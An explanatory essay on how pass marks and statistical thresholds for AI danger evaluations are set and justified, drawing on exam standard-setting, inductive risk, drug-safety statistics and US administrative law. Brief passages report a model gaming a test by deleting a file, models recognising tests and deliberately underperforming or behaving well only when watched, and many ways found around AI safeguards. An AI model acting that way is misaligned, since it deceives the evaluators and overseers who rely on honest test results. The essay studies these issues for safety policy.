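Few companies have published pass marks as precise as those of xAI, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework with two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", meaning requests for dangerous help, and be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI (2026) has since published a newer framework, so these figures may no longer be its policy. The company still measures how often its models answer harmful requests, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 refused almost all of them in chat, even when testers tried to trick it.

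Publishing numbers is better than what many companies do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all 12 companies scored below 25% for how they define the risk they will tolerate, partly because they use unmeasurable words such as "severe". But Glass's objection to fixed percentages applies to the 1-in-20 rule. Suppose a model answers 8 of 100 restricted queries and fails. If the company adds 100 cruder queries that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4% and the same model passes.

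The rule also barely addresses persistent users. If a model has an independent 1-in-20 chance of answering each attempt, someone who tries 20 phrasings of a request has a 64% chance of getting an answer. That might be acceptable for a question about picking locks but not for one about growing a pathogen.

The other mark is harder to defend, because it is difficult to think of a danger that a model poses if it lies 51% of the time but not if it lies 49% of the time. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls both marks "near-meaningless" and argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. It also reports that xAI said the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant, although the framework made no exception for coding models. The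 exact number hardly matters if a company decides which models it applies to after seeing the results.

### Half the time or four times in five

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, also uses a success rate to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then tests an agent on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

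A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, initially had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. Of these two models, only Claude Opus 4.5 would have crossed a threshold of four hours at 50%, and only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have crossed a threshold of half an hour at 80%.

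Practical considerations favor the middle of the curve, where an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Estimating a 99% horizon would take hundreds of tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. An 80% horizon is closer to what an employer wants to know before handing work to an agent. But neither 50% nor 80% marks the point at which an agent becomes dangerous, since a criminal who can easily retry may need only one success in five attempts. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 20% horizon of about 50 hours.

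METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, including that last figure, are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. By February, models had nearly exhausted the larger set, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). For stronger models, the tasks may therefore support a reliable figure at 80% but not at 50%, because the 50% horizon is longer and passes 16 hours first. A regulator who had written the 50% figure into a rule would have to wait for longer tasks.

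### One mark to rule out, another to rule in

With a single pass mark, testers must conclude that models above it have the dangerous skill and that models below it don't. The evidence often supports only one of these conclusions, so McCaslin and colleagues distinguish a mark for *ruling out* a capability from one for *ruling it in*.

One example is a multiple-choice test on solving problems in a laboratory, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Choosing among printed answers is much easier than helping with a real experiment, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help. A model that scores above 60% may have learned to recognise correct answers without being able to do much else, so its score is only weak evidence of danger and a reason to run further tests.

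A hard, realistic test can rule a capability in but not out. A model that takes over a well-defended network without help has the capability, but one that fails may have needed only a hint from a skilled person. The ministry could therefore give every model a cheap quiz on network security, clear those that do worse than beginners, and test the rest on its simulated networks. This also makes the exact marks less important, because a model that falls between them gets another test instead of a verdict. The ministry would have to decide separately how much more testing that model needs.

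Developers can still change the marks after they see a score. Under STREAM, a developer gets full credit on this point only if it states which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, briefly justifies them, and says whether it set them before or after running the test. A company whose model scored 62% could still announce that only scores above 65% are worrying, but to get full credit it would have to say that it chose 65% afterwards.

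STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could set a foolish pass mark, give a poor reason for it, date it correctly and still receive full credit. Readers could at least see the reason and criticize it.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) says a threshold should be easy for testers to measure and correspond closely to a specific threat, and that experts who look at the results should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The paper recommends debating the threshold while designing the test, because disputes do more damage once a result is in.

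In their worked example, an official worries that a software developer employed at a power station or similar site could use AI to attack it from inside. The threshold is reached if the model succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through the network and causes damage. Gekker and colleagues explain why spreading through a network matters to an insider, who doesn't need help to find the target, but they give no reason for choosing 10%. Elsewhere they say, correctly, that whether success on 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. Somebody therefore has to work through the attempts and the damage, as the ministry did.

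### A borderline model that nobody has met

Angoff's method works only if judges can picture the borderline candidate. Teachers have known many pupils who only just passed, but reviewers for the US National Academy of Education still suggested in 1993 that judges might be unable to form or keep such a picture. They called the procedure "fundamentally flawed", though other specialists defended it. Nobody has comparable experience of a model that was only just able to help with a biological attack. If a panel of virologists estimated such a model's chance of answering each question correctly, their estimates might be guesses even if they agreed closely.

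Security experts have met many hackers, so a panel of them could describe the least skilled one whose help would let a gang shut down a hospital. The panel could then set the pass mark by estimating that hacker's score on each question, or by testing real hackers and beginners and choosing a mark between the two groups' scores.

A score that shows skill in a person may not show it in a model. Someone who can answer hard questions about growing viruses has usually spent years in a laboratory and picked up many other skills that the test doesn't measure. A model may have learned the answers from textbooks. Models also find ways to score well that the test's designers didn't expect. Gekker and colleagues mention a model that was supposed to reproduce the contents of a file and got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and submitting nothing.

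Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, identify a deeper problem with borrowing from exams. Exam theory usually treats a score as a person's true ability plus random error, which averages out over enough questions. But a model's errors are often systematic. Its score can shift with the wording of a question, the instructions before it or the settings that control how the model generates text. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, and a model scores 45% with one style of question and 70% with another. Adding 1,000 questions in the first style would make testers more confident in the 45% but wouldn't reveal the 70%, so they have to vary the style too. For a dangerous skill, the higher score is usually the one that matters, since a criminal can also try different wordings.

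The bookmark method has a related problem because it assumes that questions have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so a candidate who can answer the question on page 35 can probably answer the one on page 20. A model may fail the question on page 20 and answer the one on page 35, and then no single page separates the questions it can answer from those it can't.

The contrasting-groups method would avoid guesses about imaginary models, but it needs real models already known to be dangerous or safe. For cybercrime, investigators may eventually be able to identify some by tracing which models criminals used successfully and which they gave up on. For biological weapons, a model would clearly belong in the dangerous group only after it had helped to cause a disaster.

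AI testers can learn mainly about procedure from exam boards. Judges can write down their estimates before discussing them, and the organisers can publish the spread along with the average, try a second method, and set the pass mark before anyone runs the model. Suppose the ministry had no risk model and asked ten security experts how many break-ins out of 50 would worry them. If their answers ran from 2 to 30, the experts were probably imagining different attackers, which an average of 14 would hide. The ministry would do better to ask each expert which attacker they had in mind.

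## Deciding how much testing and certainty is enough

The health ministry's limit of five break-ins out of 50 depends on its choice of 95% confidence. At 80% the limit would have been seven. The ministry can't find out which level to choose by testing more networks, because the choice depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists in any field must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

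He also wondered how sure the atomic bomb scientists had been that they wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. Compton's figure of three in a million is one answer to how sure they were, but it doesn't explain why that was enough.

Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains how it applies to tests of toxic chemicals. Toxicologists who demand stronger evidence before they call a chemical harmful will raise fewer false alarms, which burden industry with needless rules, but will miss more chemicals that make people ill. Only a better or larger study reduces both errors, and even a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. Statistics can describe the trade-off but can't determine how much illness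 is worth accepting to avoid needless regulation.

### Could testers just report a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued instead that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences, scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should say how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more certainty that it's safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If a scientist gives the probability that the batch is safe, instead of just declaring it safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether that probability is high enough. Similarly, the probability that an AI model is dangerous would help one official decide whether a few vetted hospitals may have it and another decide whether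 everyone may.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted another hypothesis, that 3% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but admitted that this was one of the most serious objections to his view.

Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate a final probability. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat livers in 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in the 1990 review couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted. The paper industry had requested that review, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

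The more borderline growths a pathologist classes as cancer, the more dangerous dioxin looks. A regulator who receives only the final probability can't undo that choice. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but at the higher doses the livers had other visible damage that revealed the dose.

AI testers make similar choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Suppose a model breaks into three of the ministry's 50 networks, refuses to attack ten, and tries and fails to break into the other 37. It passes the safety test if the testers count only the three break-ins, but not if they add the ten refusals. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, but objects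 that the company's report doesn't distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

Philosophers still disagree about how far scientists can follow Jeffrey's division of labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity*, Gregor Betz thinks scientists can largely avoid such value judgements if they express their uncertainty carefully. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers can't avoid them, while Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey. The ministry's testers could at least report the three break-ins, ten refusals and 37 failures separately. Officials could then decide how to treat the refusals, although the testers would still have chosen the networks.

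### Weighing false alarms against misses

Jeffrey's decision method is to multiply the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. For AI safeguards, this leads to a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm (adding safeguards to a safe model) and *M* the loss from a miss (leaving them off a dangerous one), each measured against making the right decision.

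- The expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- The expected cost of leaving them off is *p* × *M*.

Adding safeguards is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ministry should add safeguards when the probability of danger is above 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so people can use the rule without agreeing on what either mistake costs in euros.

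Doctors have a version of the same rule. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, explain that if a treatment's benefit to the sick is nine times its harm, a doctor should give it when the probability of disease is above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the benefits shrank relative to the harms, as the rule predicts. But a model that also included intuition and regret explained their choices better than the calculation alone.

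The rule doesn't settle how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which people dispute, but it shows how much the dispute matters. Suppose hospitals think a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm and developers think it is 99 times as bad. Both groups should want safeguards for a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. They disagree only about models whose chance of being dangerous is between 0.1% and 1%.

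One can also use the rule to infer a developer's unstated ratio from its decisions. If a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous but releases it without safeguards, the developer is treating a miss as at most nine times as bad as a false alarm. Critics can then ask the developer to defend that ratio.

The threshold also depends on the safeguard. Suppose failing to act on a dangerous model costs €999 million. If an unnecessary filter costs €1 million, the ministry should require a filter when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. If withdrawing a model unnecessarily costs €111 million, the ministry should withdraw it only when that probability exceeds 10%. A model with a 2% chance of being dangerous should therefore get the filter but stay on the market, provided the filter works.

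The rule is hard to apply because it requires the probability that a model is dangerous, which a 95% confidence level doesn't provide. Suppose dangerous models break into one network in five and safe ones into one in ten. About 5% of the dangerous models and 62% of the safe ones would pass the ministry's test. If one model in ten is dangerous before testing, a model that passes has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. If half of all models are dangerous, the chance is 7%. If the ministry's threshold is a 1% chance of danger, it should require safeguards in the second case but not in the first, although the test result is the same.

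Nobody knows the starting probability that a new kind of model is dangerous. Jeffrey discusses an alternative by the statistician Abraham Wald that doesn't need this probability, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, this rule would require safeguards on every model, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey objects that this means reasoning as if nature were an opponent who wants people to lose. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where there are real opponents, but the rule is still too crude because it would require safeguards on a chess program as well as a hacking tool.

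### Where the 5% comes from

Using a 95% confidence level means accepting a 5% chance of one kind of mistake. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised this figure in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). He chose it mainly for convenience, since about one measurement in 20 on a bell curve falls more than two standard deviations from the average. A year later, he wrote that researchers could use one in 50 or one in 100 if they preferred. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%.

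Isaac Levi defended conventions such as the 5% significance level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists commit to their profession's standards when they join it, so they don't have to weigh the consequences each time. But whoever sets the standard still makes a value judgement, and researchers didn't adopt the 5% level to judge risks such as attacks on hospitals.

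In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed tightening the standard for claims of new discoveries from 5% to 0.5%. Daniel Lakens and colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* that no single figure suits every study, and that researchers should choose an error rate ("alpha") for each one and justify it before collecting data. For the ministry, the reasons would include how many patients a miss could harm and how much a false alarm would cost developers.

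The ministry would also have to say whether the 5% limits the chance of passing a dangerous model or the chance of failing a safe one. That choice matters more here than whether the convention is 5% or 1%. The ministry's test requires evidence that a model is safe, so a model right at the limit of one break-in in five has only a 5% chance of passing. If the test instead presumed that models were safe and required evidence of danger at the same 5% level, the pass mark would rise from five break-ins to 15, and a model that can break into 30% of networks would pass 57% of the time.

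### How many clean trials are enough

For some dangers, the ministry may want to see no failures. Suppose testers send a model *n* dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than this. After 50 trials with no failures, the upper limit is about 6%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

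Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that don't appear in a trial. Nobody knows who invented the rule, but it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so testers would need about 4,600 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

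Demanding a perfect record also causes false alarms. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 78% of the time. Testers could allow one failure and keep the same 95% confidence by running about 4,700 trials, as long as they decided to do so beforehand.

The cost of running 3,000 trials depends on what each one involves. A computer can send 3,000 requests to a chatbot cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168 per attempt, so 3,000 simulated attacks at that price would cost about $500,000. Holding every test of a filter or simulated attack to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers rely heavily on analysing how parts fail and interact,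 which nobody can yet do as well for AI models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from everyday reliability to aviation's as a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

### What more trials cannot fix

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. When researchers report that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients they studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

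AI testers may not search thoroughly enough for a model's skills. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this ability.

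*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. It concludes that current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is usually a lower bound on what the model might do.

Other tests are faulty or missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven out of ten popular tests of AI agents. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. The paper also cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 questions from public tests, none of which covered the ability to evade human oversight or self-replicate.

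A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers may be able to train this out of a model using examples of the skill, but only if such examples already exist. Testers can also tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. They learn something important if it misbehaves, but a model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test.

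These problems limit how much certainty any number of trials can provide. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and a test has a 5% chance of missing a danger however often testers repeat it. Even after a million clean trials, a model would have about a 0.55% chance of being dangerous. That is good enough if the ministry's limit is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. To get below 0.1%, the ministry would need a test with less than a 0.9% chance of missing the danger. Once a test has run a few hundred times, the ministry should therefore usually spend its money on a different kind of test, or on testers who are better at finding out what a model can do.

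### Leaving a margin

Developers can allow for what their tests miss by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart write that the first safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on a *safety buffer*. The companies would test for an easier skill that they expected to appear before the dangerous one, and prepare safeguards once a model had it.

A buffer only works if the gap between the warning level and the danger level is larger than the progress a model makes between tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but nobody knows whether a smaller increase could take a model past both levels at once. The skills that mark the two levels might also appear together, in which case more frequent testing wouldn't help. A margin based on the success rate would have given no warning of the jump from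 GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network, though a count of the steps each model completed might have.

Past experience can suggest how large the margin should be. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate about fourteenfold. To allow for another improvement of that size, the ministry would have to act when a model could break into 1.4% of networks instead of 20%. By the rule of three, clearing a model would then take more than 200 networks without a single break-in. The ministry may decide this is too strict, since most models won't improve so much and safe ones would often fail, but it would then know that its threshold doesn't allow for an improvement that large.

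### Do company policies imply too much confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the review and also employed Barnett and Thiergart. The review found that no company said how much risk it would accept after adding safeguards, and that none adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability. For example, Meta described what it would do when a model reached a threshold, but its tests could only indicate that a model might have reached one.

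They also point out that OpenAI treated the two kinds of mistake differently. If a test suggested that a model was dangerous, the company could investigate further and overrule the result, but it had no way to detect a dangerous model that had passed. Such a policy reduces false alarms but not misses, which is hard to justify if misses are much worse.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since replaced the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed, but even the old ones contained partial answers. Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that tests might not reveal everything a model could do, and required staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It left out the danger of highly persuasive models because, it said, it didn't yet understand that danger well enough. Google DeepMind said in its framework that testers would try to give models extra tools, to assess the systems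 people were likely to build with them. OpenAI's later decision to count refusals as successes also guards against one kind of miss. These steps make misses less likely, but they don't show how likely misses still are.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, and the chances of missing a dangerous ability or raising a false alarm. They also want companies to state the trade-off they are willing to make between those two errors. They think even a guess is better than no number. Companies would still be tempted to guess low. But if a company put the chance that it had missed a dangerous ability at 2%, and considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it would have to explain why it hadn't added safeguards.

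## Who sets the threshold and what reasons they must give

More testing won't settle how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm, so somebody has to decide. Some philosophers argue that a fair procedure can justify choosing one threshold when reasons alone don't rule out the others.

### Fair procedures

The best-known version of this argument comes from health care. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what would entitle a US health insurer to refuse to pay for a treatment. Most people agree that an insurer with limited money should help the sickest patients and also do as much good as possible. These principles conflict when the insurer can either give one dying patient six more months or relieve a hundred people's arthritis. Daniels and Sabin thought that people who disagree about such cases could still agree on a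 fair way to decide them. They set four conditions:

1. Decision-makers publish their decisions and their reasons.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
3. People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers revise it in response to better evidence or arguments.
4. Someone enforces the other three conditions.

The health ministry could explain publicly why it allows five break-ins out of 50. It could cite patients' deaths or developers' costs, but not a developer's donations to the minister's party. A company whose model failed could try to show that some of the simulated networks were faulty, and a court could make the ministry hear the appeal.

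*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines a similar idea for choosing the values of AI systems. When people are uncertain which values are right, nobody can justify a rule by proving it correct. Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill this "justificatory gap" by giving a say to everyone the rule affects. Those who lose the vote may then have a reason to accept the result.

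Another argument for voting is that it produces better decisions, and its supporters often cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but this falls to about 16% if each has only a 45% chance. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, the theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. It might therefore support a vote among security experts on whether a simulated network is realistic, but it gives much less support to a vote on how many deaths to tolerate.

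England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for new drugs, adopted Daniels and Sabin's approach. It publishes its reasons and hears appeals, and courts can intervene. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated the maker of an Alzheimer's drug unfairly by giving it a read-only copy of the economic model behind a decision, so the company couldn't rerun the model with different assumptions.

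For years NICE generally approved drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year of life in good health. Its chairman, Michael Rawlins, and the economist Anthony Culyer admitted in 2004 that this threshold had no empirical basis. Economists later estimated that the health service could gain a healthy year by spending about £13,000 on other care, so when it spent £30,000 to gain one, other patients lost more than two. In December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs. NICE had a fair procedure for applying the threshold to each drug, but that procedure was not used to set the threshold and did not stop the government from changing it.

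Publishing everything is also riskier for AI tests. A developer that has seen the ministry's 50 networks could train its model to do badly on them, and details of a biological test could help an attacker. The ministry could publish its reasons and pass mark, and let an independent reviewer inspect the networks.

### Choosing the people who choose

People can dispute a procedure just as they dispute a number. Suppose the ministry asks a panel of nine how many break-ins out of 50 it should allow.

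| Members | Answers | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospital managers | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Three security researchers | 5, 5, 6 | 5 |
| Three developers | 9, 10, 12 | 10 |
| *All nine* | | *5* |

The limit becomes six if the ministry takes the average instead of the middle answer, and two if any member can veto a limit they consider too loose. A panel of hospital managers alone would choose three, and a panel of developers alone ten. Whoever appoints the panel and writes its voting rule therefore has a lot of influence over the result. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to deliberate with the people a system will affect, but someone still has to decide who those people are.

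The second of Daniels and Sabin's conditions has the same problem, because people disagree about who is fair-minded. A developer might call it unfair to ignore the medical discoveries that a strict threshold would delay, while a hospital might consider that argument an excuse. If the ministry sets up another panel to decide which reasons are relevant, it has to choose that panel's members too.

However, people can avoid the worst procedures without finding the perfect one. A panel of only developers is a bad choice because its members profit from a loose limit. It also helps to appoint the panel before anyone knows which models its decision will affect. An elected legislature has this advantage, since voters chose its members without knowing where each would set the threshold. But it represents only its own voters, and criminals could use a model from California to attack a hospital in Kenya.

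The survey by Schuett and colleagues suggests that experts agree more about which procedures to avoid than about how to justify a particular threshold. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest average rating of the 98, −1.43. Letting companies set them for now and governments later got −1.03, and letting governments alone set them got −0.42. Respondents were neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together (−0.03), but favoured panels that also included academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

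Respondents also agreed that thresholds should be justified (1.42), but reached no consensus on how. For risk thresholds, expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, while the risks people already accept in everyday life scored −0.02. Respondents more strongly supported setting capability thresholds by working out how a model could lead to harm (1.05). Those outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), but private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08).

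The respondents may have had a stake in the answers. Most of the people invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and could expect to sit on the kind of panel they favoured. Respondents valued advice from academic and research institutions (1.43) more than advice from the people most at risk (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some argued that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute, though such knowledge matters less for questions of value. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so thresholds may have seemed more widely accepted than they were.

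### What US courts require of a number

US federal courts can strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They have therefore had to decide how much an agency must explain when it sets a threshold.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical was safe, so it chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit before it could lower it.

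Justice Stevens illustrated significant risk with two examples instead of defining it with a number. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, whereas a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. That left a factor of a million between the two. OSHA later adopted his one-in-a-thousand example as a benchmark.

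OSHA then calculated that among 1,000 people who worked with benzene for their whole careers, about 95 would die of leukaemia caused by exposure under the old limit and about ten under the new one. In 1987 it again set the limit at one part per million, the same number the Court had rejected, but it now had evidence that the old limit was dangerous and that the new one would save lives. The remaining risk was ten times the one-in-a-thousand benchmark, and OSHA stopped there because it did not think industry could feasibly go lower.

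Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, had a different objection. He thought Congress had avoided the hardest question, whether an agency could ever accept some deaths because preventing them cost too much. In his view, elected legislators had to answer it themselves. The other justices didn't adopt this position, but it matches the worry that an agency may settle a contested premise while appearing only to calculate.

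The best-known statement of what an agency must explain comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, US road safety regulators ordered carmakers to install airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. They cancelled the order in 1981, mainly because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could detach, so the belts might save few lives. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags, an obvious alternative if detachable belts didn't work.

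The Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to put down to a difference of opinion. Judges can't supply a better reason on its behalf. The Court accepted that regulators often have to act on incomplete data, but said they couldn't justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty".

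Courts are much less strict about exactly where an agency sets a threshold. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), an appeals court said an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air", but upheld the communications regulator's figure because it reflected an informed judgement. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Jones* (2013), the same court asked whether an agency's numbers were "within a zone of reasonableness, not whether its numbers are precisely right". The Supreme Court also used the phrase "zone of reasonableness" in 2021.

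An agency can still lose in court if its range depends on a bad analysis. The US communications regulator once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers. In 2009 an appeals court struck down this limit because the regulator had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television, which could have moved the whole range. The judges did not ask why the limit was 30% instead of 31%.

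By these standards, the health ministry would have to explain why it uses simulated networks, how a break-in rate of one in five relates to patients' deaths, and why it rejected obvious alternatives, such as making hospitals update their software. It wouldn't have to explain why it tests a model on 50 networks instead of 51. The law therefore prohibits capricious choices but allows choices that the reasons don't fully settle. When the premises are contested, courts mostly defer to whoever has the legal authority to decide. Rehnquist, dissenting in part in *State Farm*, thought an agency could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently after an election brought in a new president.

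Requiring regulators to give reasons can discourage them from setting standards or delay the standards they do set. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court challenges had pushed road safety regulators away from writing new standards and towards recalling defective cars. An AI regulator that needs three years to assemble evidence for a threshold could justify it well, but only after the models it covers are obsolete.

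These rules also don't cover most existing AI thresholds, because they apply to federal agencies. California's legislature set its thresholds of 50 victims and 10^26 operations by law. Courts usually uphold a legislature's economic regulations if they can imagine a rational basis for them, even one the legislators never mentioned. They don't apply even this test to a company's own safety policy. EU legislators face somewhat stricter rules, because the EU's treaties require its legal acts to state reasons. If the European Commission changes the threshold of 10^25 operations, it will have to explain why, and EU courts could annul the change if they found a clear error.

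### Who decides in late 2026

In California, developers choose their own thresholds. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in mistakes. Disclosure should also give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

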